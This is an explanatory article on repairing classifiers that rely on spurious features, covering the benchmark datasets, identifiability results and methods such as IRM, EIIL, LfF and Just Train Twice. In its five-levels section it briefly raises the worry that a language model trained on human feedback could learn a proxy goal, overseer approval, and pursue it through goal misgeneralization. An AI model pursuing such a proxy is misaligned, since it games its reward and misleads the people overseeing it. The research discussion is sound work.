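# What assumptions let spurious-feature repair work without shifted data

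## The repair task and the data that may be available

A classifier is a model that learns to sort inputs into categories from a training set, a collection of examples labeled with the right answer. A *spurious feature* is a property of the input that correlates with the label in training but may not elsewhere. The *intended feature* is the property the designers want the model to use. *Repair* is any change to training, or to the trained model, that shifts the model's reliance from a spurious feature to the intended one.

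Some of the best-known cases come from medicine. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) describes a pneumonia detector for chest X-rays that relied on hospital-specific markers in the images, which worked because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) gives the example of X-rays of collapsed lungs, many of which show the thin drain that doctors insert as treatment. A classifier that learns to detect drains will do badly on the untreated patients it is meant for.

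Researchers have not settled on a name for the problem. Delzer and Bender list names including shortcut learning, simplicity bias and the Clever Hans effect (after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to unrelated signals). They complain that each community mostly cites its own work. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, add dataset bias and group robustness.

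### Professors and nurses

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained a linear classifier on top of Pythia-70M, a small language model, to tell from a short biography whether its subject is a professor or a nurse. The training set contained only biographies of male professors, labeled 0, and female nurses, labeled 1. They wanted a classifier that gets the profession right for men and women alike.

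Two rules fit those labels perfectly, one based on profession and the other on gender. A *counterexample* would distinguish them. This is an example on which the intended and spurious features point to different answers, here a female professor or a male nurse. A training set with no counterexamples is *fully confounded*.

Gender is spurious here only because the designers wanted to predict profession. If they had wanted a gender detector, they could have used the same biographies and labels, and profession would have been the spurious feature. *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a textbook by Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), makes the general point that the task comes from people rather than from the data. An answer is *identifiable* when it is the only one that fits the available data and the stated assumptions. The biographies alone fit both a profession detector and a gender detector,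 as an impossibility theorem states precisely, so a repair has to use something from outside them.

Researchers split the examples into groups to see which rule a classifier follows. A *group* is all the examples that share one label and one value of the spurious feature, so two professions and two genders make four groups.

| Group | In the training set? | Going by profession | Going by gender |
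|---|---|---|---|
| Male professors | Yes | Right | Right |
| Female nurses | Yes | Right | Right |
| Female professors | No | Right | Wrong |
| Male nurses | No | Right | Wrong |

Both rules score 100% on the training set. On a *balanced set*, a labelled set in which every group is equally common, the gender rule scores 50%. Random guessing would average the same score, but the gender rule is always right on two groups and always wrong on the other two. *Worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst, is 0% for the gender rule and 100% for the profession rule.

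Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, state the contrast as two training objectives. Let $\alpha_g$ be the share of training examples that fall in group $g$, and $L_g(f)$ the average loss (a measure of error) of model $f$ on that group. *Ordinary training*, known in the literature as empirical risk minimization or ERM, looks for the model with the lowest average loss on the training set:

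$$\min_f \sum_g \alpha_g L_g(f)$$

Worst-group training looks instead for the model whose worst group is least bad:

$$\min_f \max_g L_g(f)$$

In the professor and nurse training set, $\alpha_g$ is zero for female professors and male nurses, so a model can get every one of them wrong without increasing its training loss. The second objective does not help, since its maximum can only be taken over groups that have examples. It can help once the training set contains a few counterexamples, provided that someone has recorded the group of every training example.

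### The standard test cases

The biographies come from *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019), a dataset of 397,340 English-language biographies. De-Arteaga and colleagues collected them by searching web pages for lines that open with a name followed by "is a" and an occupation. The biographies cover 28 occupations, from professor (118,400 biographies) down to rapper (1,406). The model predicts the occupation from the text after the first sentence, and the gender label comes from the pronouns. Removing first names and pronouns is not enough to repair such a classifier, since De-Arteaga and colleagues found that gender gaps in the predictions remained. The full dataset includes male nurses and female professors, but Marks and colleagues left them out so that gender and occupation were fully confounded in their training set.

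Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The label is waterbird or landbird, and the spurious feature is the background, either water or land (forest). In training, 95% of each kind of bird appears on the matching background. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) reports 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. A rule that used only the background would get 95% of these 4,795 images right but have a worst-group accuracy of zero. Kirichenko and colleagues also made a fully confounded version by removing the 5% of images where the bird and background don't match.

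CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs. In the usual test, the label is hair colour (blond or dark) and the spurious feature is gender. Of the 162,770 training images, 1,387 show blond men. Because the photographs were collected rather than assembled, an experimenter cannot simply make more images of blond men by pasting pictures together, as one can with Waterbirds.

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) introduced Colored MNIST in *Invariant Risk Minimization* by colouring greyscale images of handwritten digits red or green. The label records whether the digit is low (0 to 4) or high (5 to 9), but they flipped a random quarter of the labels, so the digit's shape, the intended feature, agrees with the label only 75% of the time. Colour agrees with it 80% of the time in one part of the training data, 90% in another and 10% in the test data. Each part is an *environment*, meaning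 data collected under one set of conditions, with its own strength of spurious correlation. Colour predicts the label better than shape throughout training, so a model that uses shape instead gets a lower training score. Colour can still be identified as the spurious feature because its reliability changes between environments, while that of shape stays the same.

Waterbirds and Colored MNIST are stylized and may not closely resemble the problems people have in practice. Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Debiasing*, observe that builders of such datasets usually draw the favoured groups with a probability above 95%, so nearly every example carries a strong spurious cue. In real-world data the cue tends to be weaker and rarer. Their example is COCO, a large set of everyday photographs. Skateboards tend to appear with men in COCO, but most of its pictures don't involve skateboards.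 Success on Waterbirds therefore shows only that a method works against one strong spurious feature that the experimenters knew about beforehand.

### Five levels of data

*Shifted data* are data from a distribution in which counterexamples are more common than in training. According to Marks and colleagues, nearly all earlier work on the problem relies on labelled data in which the spurious feature predicts the label less well than the intended one does. The amount of such data available varies widely. Mucsányi and colleagues arrange the possibilities in a grid, according to whether the training set contains any counterexamples, whether anyone has marked them, and whether examples from the setting where the model will be used are available, with or without labels. The possibilities can be placed on a single scale of five levels, from least data to most.

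**(a) A fully confounded training set and nothing else.** The grid's entry for this case is "Impossible to solve". The case can arise in practice when the inputs for different classes come from different sources, so that no counterexample ever turns up. Marks and colleagues also mention the worry that, when language models are trained on human feedback, an overseer's approval and desirable behaviour may predict the reward equally well. A system trained this way could acquire a *proxy goal*, one that earns the same reward as the intended goal in training but differs from it elsewhere. Competently pursuing the proxy goal outside the training conditions would be *goal misgeneralization*.

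"Nothing else" is a strict condition that few experiments meet. As Mucsányi and colleagues stress, a model that has already trained on other data still draws on that data, and the biography classifier is built on a language model of this kind. Marks and colleagues' repair also relies on human judgement. It uses a *sparse autoencoder*, a network trained to rewrite a model's internal activity as a sum of a few, often interpretable, features. A person reviews those features and removes the irrelevant ones by *ablation*, which means switching off an internal feature, or removing a direction from the model's activity, to see or change what the model does.

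**(b) The same, plus unlabelled inputs from elsewhere.** These inputs may be new biographies, some of them of male nurses, with no profession recorded. The gender rule and the profession rule agree on the whole training set but disagree on the male nurses, so the new inputs show where the rules conflict but not which one is right. Lee and colleagues, who work at this level, give the example of a classifier trained only on pictures of cows on grass and camels on sand. Unlabelled pictures can reveal that an animal rule and a background rule disagree on a cow in the desert, but someone still has to label that one picture, or inspect the two rules and choose.

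**(c) A training set with a few unmarked counterexamples.** The standard example is Waterbirds without its group labels, where 240 of the 4,795 images contradict the background rule but are not marked. The data now contain the information needed to reject that rule. The difficulty is finding those images and giving them weight, because a large network can memorize a few exceptions and keep using the background for everything else. Knowing each example's environment, as in Colored MNIST, also helps partially, because it reveals a correlation that varies between environments, though it doesn't mark individual counterexamples.

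**(d) A small labelled balanced set.** Kirichenko and colleagues assume one. One use is to train the model, or retrain part of it, on this set. The other is tuning, which means training many versions of a model with different settings (such as how long to train) and keeping the one with the best worst-group accuracy on the balanced set. Tuning is easy to overlook as a use of data because it changes no weights directly, but the choice of model still depends on the counterexamples in the set.

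**(e) Plenty of shifted data.** Ordinary training on the shifted data is possible here, so little of the repair problem remains. Marks and colleagues train one classifier this way, on their balanced biographies, only as a baseline for the others.

### What "no group labels" means

Many papers present their methods as needing no group labels, which is usually true only of the training set. These methods often work at level (c), with counterexamples mixed into the training data, and many of them then use something like level (d) for tuning.

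*Just Train Twice* (2021) is the clearest case of a method that uses no group labels in training but still relies on them for tuning. The paper calls group labels on the validation set, the held-out data used for tuning, "still critical" for this whole family of methods. *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* (2023) likewise acknowledges that its method runs without group labels on the training set but performs best only after tuning on a validation set that has them. Kirichenko and colleagues reviewed the earlier methods, including those that infer the groups, and noted that all of them tune on validation data in which the rare groups are well represented. The comparison of 20 methods in *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) therefore distinguishes between knowing the spurious feature in both training and validation data, in validation data only,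 and in neither.

Validation data can help considerably. Sagawa and colleagues deliberately split each kind of bird in the Waterbirds validation set evenly between land and water. About 600 of the 1,199 validation images are therefore counterexamples, more than twice as many as in the training set. They disclose this and warn that a validation set split off from real training data would also be skewed, making tuning harder and noisier. Delzer and Bender object that the papers introducing repair methods have often used validation data with ample counterexamples, while both counterexamples and group labels are scarce in safety-critical work.

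Mucsányi and colleagues warn that conference papers often claim success from fully confounded data alone but usually rely on a "hidden ingredient". Readers should therefore check which level a repair result belongs to, counting the data used for tuning. A method that works with 600 labelled counterexamples in the validation set may not help someone whose data contains only male professors and female nurses.

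At every level, the methods rely on one or more of four assumptions. The first is that the model learns the spurious feature before the intended one, so its early behaviour reveals the spurious rule. The second is that the two rules differ in simplicity, so the intended rule can be selected by a *simplicity prior* (a preference, before seeing data, for rules with shorter descriptions or lower complexity) or by a deliberate bias against simple rules. The third is that a small balanced dataset exists or that someone can make one. The fourth is that people can inspect the features a model uses and judge which are relevant to the task.

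## Why the training data alone cannot identify the intended feature

In the fully confounded biographies, every professor is male and every nurse is female, so the profession rule and the gender rule give the same answer for every person and have the same loss on every example. Adding another million such biographies would not distinguish the two rules. Reweighting the examples wouldn't either, because the weights multiply losses that are already equal.

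A few counterexamples can identify the intended feature only if that feature predicts the label perfectly. On Waterbirds they can, in principle, because the bird matches every label and the background predicts 240 of them incorrectly. If the intended feature is also sometimes wrong, an example on which the two features disagree doesn't show which one is intended, because the intended feature could be the one that mispredicts the label.

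*ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) proved that counterexamples are not enough in general. Researchers in this area usually assume that the intended feature is the *invariant feature*, whose relation to the label stays the same in every environment. The paper showed that no number of examples can determine which feature is invariant if the data are *pooled*, meaning that inputs and labels from several environments are mixed with no record of which example came from where.

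### Two causal stories with the same data

One example, modelled on Colored MNIST, has a binary label and two binary features, which can be called shape and colour. The data come from two equally sized environments. In the pooled data, shape matches the label 75% of the time and colour 85%.

Suppose first that shape is the intended feature. Shape is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the label copies shape with probability 0.75. Colour then copies the label with probability 0.8 in one environment and 0.9 in the other, an average of 0.85.

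Now suppose that colour is the intended feature. Colour is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the label copies colour with probability 0.85. Shape then copies the label with probability 0.8 in one environment and 0.7 in the other, which averages to 0.75.

In both stories the spurious feature depends only on the label. Whether it matches the label is therefore independent of whether the intended feature does, and the probabilities multiply:

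| What matches the label | If shape is intended | If colour is intended | Pooled probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both features | 0.75 × 0.85 | 0.85 × 0.75 | 0.6375 |
| Shape only | 0.75 × 0.15 | 0.15 × 0.75 | 0.1125 |
| Colour only | 0.25 × 0.85 | 0.85 × 0.25 | 0.2125 |
| Neither feature | 0.25 × 0.15 | 0.15 × 0.25 | 0.0375 |

Labels 0 and 1 are equally common in both stories, so these four numbers determine the whole joint distribution of shape, colour and label. An algorithm that receives only the pooled data therefore gets the same input in both stories. It will fail to generalize in at least one of them, whatever mix of shape and colour it uses. More data would only make its estimates of the four numbers more precise.

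Shape and colour disagree on about a third of the examples here (0.1125 + 0.2125), so a shortage of counterexamples isn't the problem. Choosing the better predictor doesn't identify the intended feature either, because colour is the better predictor in both stories.

The stories do come apart within environments, because only the intended feature is equally reliable in both. Pooling averages this difference away.

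*Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (2023) gives an even more symmetrical example using graphs (nodes joined by links). A number sets how strongly each part of the graph correlates with the label. For the invariant part, it is 0.2 in both environments. For the spurious part, it is 0.1 in one environment and 0.3 in the other. When the environments are pooled, the number is 0.2 for both parts, so swapping them changes nothing in the data. In the paper's tests, two methods that try to infer the environments did worse than ordinary training.

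### What the theorem presupposes

Lin and colleagues' Theorem 1 generalizes the example. Let $X_v$ be the invariant features, $X_s$ the spurious features and $Y$ the label. For any pooled distribution $P(X, Y)$ with $P(X_s, Y) \neq 0$, the features can be divided differently, into $X'_v$ and $X'_s$, so that $X'_v$ includes some of the spurious features and the new division, with suitable noise, generates the same $P(X, Y)$.

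The proof swaps the roles of the features. With one feature of each kind, it rests on a standard way of factoring the joint distribution:

$$P(X_v, X_s, Y) = P(X_s)\,P(Y \mid X_s)\,P(X_v \mid Y, X_s)$$

The right-hand side describes a way to generate data by drawing the spurious feature first, then a label given that feature, then the formerly invariant feature given both. The spurious feature causes the label in this process, yet the resulting data have exactly the original distribution. When there are several invariant features, the proof exchanges just one of them.

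For the theorem, Lin and colleagues assume that a structural causal model produced the data, so each variable is a function of its direct causes plus noise. They define the invariant features as the direct causes of the label, though they acknowledge that the literature has no single definition. They also assume that the input preserves both the invariant and the spurious features, and that the learner has only inputs and labels.

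They place no limit on how complicated the swapped mechanism may be, so assuming that the true mechanism is simple could rule out some of the alternatives. That assumption would not help choose between shape and colour, though, because the two explanations are equally simple.

Environment labels are often missing. *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization* (2026) assumes pooled data because clinical datasets often lack reliable or relevant metadata, such as which scanner took an image. *Quantifying Distributional Invariance in Causal Subgraph for IRM-Free Graph Generalization* (2025) treats it as established that nobody can recover the real environments without external information.

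### Known environments and inferred ones

Arjovsky and colleagues designed Colored MNIST to test invariant risk minimization (IRM), which requires environment labels. IRM looks for a representation of the input on which one classifier is optimal in every environment. In their example, 80% of the cows in one country's pictures stand on grass, and 90% in another's. A classifier that relied on grass would have to give it more weight in the second country than in the first, so no single grass-based classifier is optimal in both.

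The practical version of IRM minimizes

$$\sum_{e} \Big[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \,\big\|\nabla_{w \mid w = 1.0}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi)\big\|^2 \Big],$$

where $R^e(\Phi)$ is the loss of model $\Phi$ in environment $e$, and $w$ is a dummy multiplier on the model's output. The second term is large when scaling the output up or down, which makes the model more or less confident, would quickly reduce the loss in that environment. The constant $\lambda$ sets how much this counts. Take the story in which shape is intended. A model that trusts colour at 85% is overconfident where colour is right 80% of the time and underconfident where it is right 90% of the time, so it incurs a penalty in both environments. A model that trusts shape at 75% incurs none.

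Shuffling all the data together, which is standard practice, destroys the information that IRM needs. Splitting the shuffled data at random doesn't restore it, because both halves follow the same distribution.

*Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2020) proposed EIIL, a method that needs no environment labels. EIIL starts with a reference model, usually one from ordinary training. It holds that model fixed and divides the training examples into two groups to maximize the model's IRM penalty. It then runs IRM, or a similar method, as though the groups were real environments. Creager and colleagues prove that if the reference model uses only the spurious feature, the split that maximizes the penalty puts the examples where that feature matches the label in one group and the rest in the other.

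In the EIIL paper's experiments, the method reached 68.4% test accuracy on Colored MNIST, against 13.8% for ordinary training and 65.5% for IRM with the true environments. On Waterbirds, it raised worst-group accuracy from 60.3% to 78.7%, not far below the 84.6% of a method that had group labels.

This does not contradict the theorem, because EIIL gets extra information from its reference model, as the pooled probabilities show. If the reference model uses colour, EIIL puts the 85% of examples whose colour matches the label in one group and the other 15% in the second. Shape matches the label in 0.6375/0.85 = 75% of the first group and 0.1125/0.15 = 75% of the second, so shape looks stable, and EIIL keeps it and drops colour. If the reference model had used shape, colour would have matched the label in 85% of each group (0.6375/0.75 and 0.2125/0.25), and EIIL would have kept colour. Each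 feature looks invariant in the groups built from the other, so the reference model determines which one EIIL keeps.

Creager and colleagues saw this when they varied the share of flipped labels in Colored MNIST. With more than 20% flipped, ordinary training learned colour, and EIIL matched or beat IRM. With fewer than 10% flipped, shape predicted the label better than colour did, so ordinary training learned shape, and EIIL failed. When they replaced the reference model with a hand-coded colour detector, EIIL did well at every noise level.

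### Swapping the roles of shape and colour

Lin and colleagues tested the same weakness by changing which feature was intended. They built a second dataset, MCOLOR, to use alongside Colored MNIST. In MCOLOR, colour determines the label and shape is spurious. In each test set, the spurious feature matches the label only 10% of the time. They compared four methods, including LfF (Learning from Failure), which gives extra weight to the examples that a deliberately biased model gets wrong.

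| Method | Environment labels | Test accuracy, shape intended | Test accuracy, colour intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| LfF | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

IRM came close to the best possible result on both datasets, which is the score of a model that saw only the intended feature (72.1% and 85.0%). Each of the other methods did badly on one dataset. Ordinary training and LfF mostly followed colour whether or not it was the intended feature, and EIIL mostly followed shape.

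The training accuracies also support this. A method that cannot distinguish two datasets should score about the same on both. Ordinary training got 86.4% on one training set and 86.3% on the other, LfF got 76.7% and 76.6%, and EIIL got 72.5% and 74.0%. But IRM, which had the environment labels, got 71.4% and 84.9%.

The judgement that a digit classifier should not go by colour comes from the task and not from the data, though it is so obvious that MCOLOR may seem contrived. The same is true of the choice of profession over gender.

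Even when the reference model relies on spurious features, the groups inferred from it may not be enough to remove them. Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?*, analysed data with two spurious features that are independent of each other given the label, such as an object's colour and its background. EIIL splits the data so that the more predictive feature is more reliable in one group than in the other, but the weaker feature can remain equally reliable in both. The final classifier then still uses the weaker feature. They also show that the inferred groups need the same mix of labels, but on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, the ratio of one label to another was 2.87 in one of EIIL's groups and 0.17 in the other.

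### How much the environments must differ

IRM's success on both datasets depended on environments in which the spurious correlation really did vary. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, measure this variation with a separation parameter $\gamma$. In the simplest case, where each environment $e$ just shifts the average values $\mu^{(e)}$ of the spurious features, it is

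$$\gamma = \max_{e,\,e'} \big\| \mu^{(e)} - \mu^{(e')} \big\|_\infty ,$$

the largest difference in any one spurious feature's average between any two environments. The general definition makes the same comparison among inputs whose invariant features are equal.

Most of the theory concerns a linear model with normally distributed variables. Each spurious feature is a multiple of the label plus noise, and the multiple may differ between environments. If the multiple is the same in every environment, all the environments have the same joint distribution. Every candidate set of features then passes the invariance test, and no amount of data can identify the right one. Colored MNIST would have this problem if colour matched the label 85% of the time in both training environments. Colour would be as stably related to the label as shape is, and would predict it better, so IRM's invariance penalty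 would not discourage using colour.

A large $\gamma$ does not guarantee success, because one spurious feature may vary a lot while another hardly varies. Zhou and colleagues' sufficient condition is that the differences between environments cover every spurious direction. Meeting it takes at least one more environment than there are spurious directions, though fewer environments can be enough if the spurious features vary in a more structured way.

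When the differences do cover every direction, the number of examples needed grows as $1/\gamma^2$, so halving the separation $\gamma$ quadruples it. In simulations, raising $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of invariant features correctly selected from 20% to 100%. In a separate test, increasing the sample size tenfold raised that share from 70% to 100%. Zhou and colleagues conclude that when diversity is low, collecting data under new conditions usually helps more than collecting more under the old ones.

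The evidence from image benchmarks is weaker. On Colored MNIST, IRM's worst-group accuracy rose from 61% with no diversity to 84% with high diversity, but ordinary training also improved, from 54% to 76%, so IRM's lead barely changed. The more diverse version was apparently easier for any method, so the comparison provides little evidence about whether diversity helps IRM in particular.

Zhou and colleagues also show that an identifiable answer can be computationally infeasible to find. They construct datasets with a single predictive invariant direction and enough examples for an exhaustive search to find it, but the search takes exponential time. Any algorithm that found the direction in polynomial time (time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size) would also solve a certain sparse recovery problem, in which a few relevant variables are hidden among many. If that problem is as hard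 as they assume, no polynomial-time algorithm exists for these datasets. Two environments are enough for the construction.

The hardness assumption is plausible but unproven. It resembles known results about finding a hidden cluster of mutually connected nodes in a random graph, but Zhou and colleagues note that it doesn't follow from them. The result concerns a worst case, and they think Waterbirds, CelebA and Colored MNIST have enough structure for efficient methods to work. Still, in simulations with 20 features, the best fast method needed up to 27 times as many examples as exhaustive search, so a failed repair doesn't prove that the data were insufficient to identify the intended feature.

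### Networks are not neutral between rules

A network's architecture and training procedure favour some rules over others, and in practice a network ends up with one rule even when several fit the data. This is compatible with the theorem, which is only about what the data determine. Lin and colleagues themselves suggest that such biases explain why methods like EIIL succeed on the usual benchmarks. If so, the bias has to count as an assumption, which for EIIL is that ordinary training relies mainly on the spurious feature.

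In another of Lin and colleagues' simulations, a more reliable intended feature made EIIL harmful. The spurious feature pointed to the correct label 99.9% of the time in the first half of the period covered and 70% in the second, or about 85% overall. When the intended feature was right 80% of the time, EIIL raised accuracy in the worst of four test environments from 25.8% under ordinary training to 49.2%. When the intended feature was right 90% of the time, EIIL lowered that accuracy from 57.3% to 16.8%, probably because the reference model had begun to use the intended feature.

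Results on real data were also mixed. EIIL improved accuracy on an unseen continent from 58.3% to 64.8% when classifying land cover from satellite measurements, but its average error in predicting house prices was roughly double that of ordinary training. Lin and colleagues' own method infers environments from metadata, such as the year a house was built, instead of from a reference model.

Studying networks more closely would not remove the need for an assumption. Experiments can show that a given network tends to learn colour before shape, or backgrounds before birds, but whether the feature it learns first is spurious depends on what the designers want.

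Creager and colleagues left open how to choose a reference model in general. They raise the possibility of using validation data with the kind of shift expected in deployment, and picking a reference model that does much worse on that data than on the training data. That could work, but it requires shifted data.

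## Assuming that the spurious feature is learned first

Many methods assume that a network learns the spurious feature first. They therefore look early in ordinary training for a model that relies on that feature, like the reference model that EIIL needs.

An example is *aligned* if the intended and spurious features point to the same answer, as they do for a male professor in the biographies. The assumption is that the network's predictions follow the spurious feature early in training, so its errors at that point are mostly counterexamples. If so, the errors identify the counterexamples without group labels, and a second round of training can give them more weight. But following the spurious feature early doesn't guarantee that the errors are mostly counterexamples, because a half-trained network also gets aligned examples wrong when they are blurry, mislabelled or from a rare class.

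### When theory predicts this order

Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, derived a condition for the order in a simplified model of a very wide network with two classes. Let $\alpha$ be the share of aligned examples, and let $\beta^s$ and $\beta^c$ be the strengths of the spurious and intended features. The spurious feature comes first if

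$$\beta^s(2\alpha - 1) > \beta^c .$$

The factor $2\alpha - 1$ is the share of aligned examples minus the share of counterexamples, which pull the network away from the spurious feature. With 95% aligned examples, as in Waterbirds, the spurious feature needs to be only about 1.1 times as strong as the intended one, but with 60% it needs to be five times as strong. When the condition holds, the expected loss is, for an initial period, below $\log 2$ on aligned examples and above it on counterexamples. A coin-flip prediction between two classes has a loss of $\log 2$ (about 0.69), so the network does worse than chance on the counterexamples.

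Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, derived a similar condition for a two-layer network, which behaves almost like a linear model in its first steps. During those steps, a feature's contribution to the output grows with its squared magnitude times a net count of examples. For the intended feature, the count is the size of the class. For the spurious feature, it is the number of examples in the class that have the feature minus the number in the other class that have it. In Waterbirds, 1,057 waterbirds and 184 landbirds appear on water, so the net count for water is 873, compared with 1,113 waterbirds in all. Water's contribution therefore grows faster than the bird's only if its squared magnitude is more than about 1.3 times as large.

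A practitioner cannot use either condition to check in advance whether the assumption holds, because both depend on feature strengths that nobody knows. But Fazla and Hashemi observed the predicted order on Waterbirds. They took training images of landbirds on land, separated the bird from the background, and fed each part to the network every few epochs (passes through the training data). The network's output settled much sooner for the background than for the bird.

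### Learning from Failure

*Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) introduced LfF, a method that trains two networks side by side on the same batches of examples.

The first network, $f_B$, is meant to be biased. It minimizes the *generalized cross-entropy*

$$\mathrm{GCE} = \frac{1 - p_y^{\,q}}{q},$$

where $p_y$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct label and $q$ is a setting between 0 and 1. As $q$ approaches 0, this becomes the ordinary cross-entropy loss, $\mathrm{CE} = -\log p_y$. Its gradient is $p_y^{\,q}$ times the ordinary gradient, so an example counts for more if the network already gets it right. With $q = 0.7$, an example at $p_y = 0.9$ keeps 93% of its gradient, and one at $p_y = 0.1$ keeps 20%. Whatever the network picks up first therefore reinforces itself.

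The second network, $f_D$, is the one to keep. It minimizes ordinary cross-entropy, with each example $x$ weighted by its relative difficulty for the two networks:

$$W(x) = \frac{\mathrm{CE}(f_B(x), y)}{\mathrm{CE}(f_B(x), y) + \mathrm{CE}(f_D(x), y)} .$$

If the biased network gives the correct label of an aligned example a probability of 0.95 and the second network gives it 0.7, their losses are 0.05 and 0.36, and the example's weight is about 0.13. On a counterexample where the probabilities are 0.05 and 0.5, the losses are 3.0 and 0.69, and the weight is about 0.81. The second network therefore learns mostly from examples that the biased network gets wrong.

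### Just Train Twice

*Just Train Twice* replaces the two interacting networks with two separate rounds of training. The method, JTT, has four steps:

1. Train an identification model $\hat f_{\mathrm{id}}$ in the ordinary way, but stop after $T$ steps.
2. Collect the training examples that it misclassifies into an error set, $E = \{(x_i, y_i) : \hat f_{\mathrm{id}}(x_i) \neq y_i\}$.
3. Copy each example in $E$ so that it appears $\lambda_{\mathrm{up}}$ times.
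4. Train a new model on the enlarged dataset.

The last two steps minimize

$$\lambda_{\mathrm{up}} \sum_{(x,y) \in E} \ell(x, y) + \sum_{(x,y) \notin E} \ell(x, y),$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on one example. Both $T$ and $\lambda_{\mathrm{up}}$ need tuning on validation data with group labels.

In an invented example, a training set has 950 aligned examples and 50 counterexamples, and the error set contains 30 of the aligned examples and 40 of the counterexamples. If each example in the error set gets a weight of 20, the counterexamples count as 40 × 20 + 10 = 810 examples and the aligned ones as 30 × 20 + 920 = 1,520. The counterexamples' share of the training set rises from 5% to about 35%. A model that uses only the spurious feature gets all the counterexamples wrong, so learning the intended feature would now reduce its weighted training error much more.

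A larger weight has limited benefits. The counterexamples' share can never exceed 57% (40/70), because the aligned examples in the error set are upweighted too. The ten counterexamples outside the error set also count for less as the weight increases.

Suppose that all 1,000 examples are aligned. The early model still makes some mistakes, perhaps on 30 unusual images, and JTT copies those 20 times. But the training data still contains no counterexamples. Reweighting fully confounded data in any way gives the second model no reason to prefer the intended rule, and LfF has the same limit. Nam and colleagues explicitly assume that counterexamples exist.

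### Evidence that the order is real

Nam and colleagues used a version of Colored MNIST in which each of the ten digits has its own usual colour. When the digit was the intended feature, a network trained on data without the correlation scored 96.4% on a balanced test set, but one trained on the correlated data scored 50.3%. When colour was the intended feature and the digit was spurious, the scores were 100.0% and 99.97%. They found the same asymmetry in photographs of objects degraded with different kinds of image corruption. Accuracy fell from 80.0% to 22.7% when the corruption was spurious, and from 99.6% to 98.3% when the object was spurious.

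The loss curves followed the same pattern. When the spurious feature was the easier one, the loss on aligned examples quickly fell to nearly zero. The loss on counterexamples rose at first and began to fall only once the aligned loss was near zero. When the spurious feature was the harder one, the two curves were almost indistinguishable.

This supports a conditional version of the assumption: if a spurious feature is easier to learn than the intended one, the network learns it first and it does harm. If the intended feature is easier, no repair is needed, and LfF can make things slightly worse, as it did when Lin and colleagues made colour the intended feature.

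LfF's advantage over ordinary training grew as counterexamples became scarcer. The table shows accuracy on balanced Colored MNIST images, with the digit as the intended feature.

| Aligned share of training data | Ordinary training | LfF | Worst-group training with group labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95.0% | 77.6% | 85.4% | 84.5% |
| 98.0% | 62.3% | 80.5% | 76.3% |
| 99.0% | 50.3% | 74.0% | 71.3% |
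| 99.5% | 35.3% | 63.4% | 59.7% |

On CelebA, LfF raised accuracy on the counterexamples from 52.5% to 81.2% when classifying hair colour, but only from 33.8% to 45.5% when detecting heavy makeup.

The natural learning order was not enough by itself. When Nam and colleagues trained the biased network with ordinary cross-entropy, LfF's accuracy at 99% aligned data dropped from 74.0% to 49.9%, no better than ordinary training. An ordinary network eventually gets about half of the counterexamples right, so its errors don't reliably identify them. LfF avoids this by amplifying the network's early reliance on the spurious feature, and JTT by stopping training before that reliance fades.

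The JTT paper compares worst-group accuracy on four datasets, two of which are text. In MultiNLI, the task is to say how two sentences relate, and negation words are a spurious sign of contradiction. In CivilComments, the task is to detect toxic comments, and mentions of demographic groups are a spurious sign of toxicity.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | LfF | JTT | Worst-group training with group labels |
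|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 78.0% | 86.7% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.2% | 77.2% | 81.1% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 70.2% | 72.6% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 57.4% | 58.8% | 69.3% | 69.9% |

On average, JTT closed 75% of the gap between ordinary training and the method with full group labels, with results ranging from 48% on MultiNLI to 95% on CivilComments. Its average accuracy was 4.2 points below the best method's. The CivilComments result is weak evidence for the assumption, because simply balancing the two labels did about as well there as using the group labels.

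### What the error set actually contains

*Just Train Twice* also breaks down the error sets by group. For Waterbirds, it reports each group's *enrichment*, which is the group's share of the error set divided by its share of the training data. Multiplying each group's enrichment by its size gives the approximate make-up of the error set.

| Group | Share of training data | Enrichment | Implied share of error set |
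|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 1.2% | 15.92 | 19% |
| Landbirds on water | 3.8% | 6.97 | 27% |
| Waterbirds on water | 22.0% | 2.40 | 53% |
| Landbirds on land | 73.0% | 0.02 | 1% |

So more than half of the examples that the early model got wrong were aligned, and the claim that the errors are "mostly counterexamples" is literally false on the field's standard test case. Counterexamples are still about nine times as common in the error set as in the training data, which is evidently enough for JTT to work.

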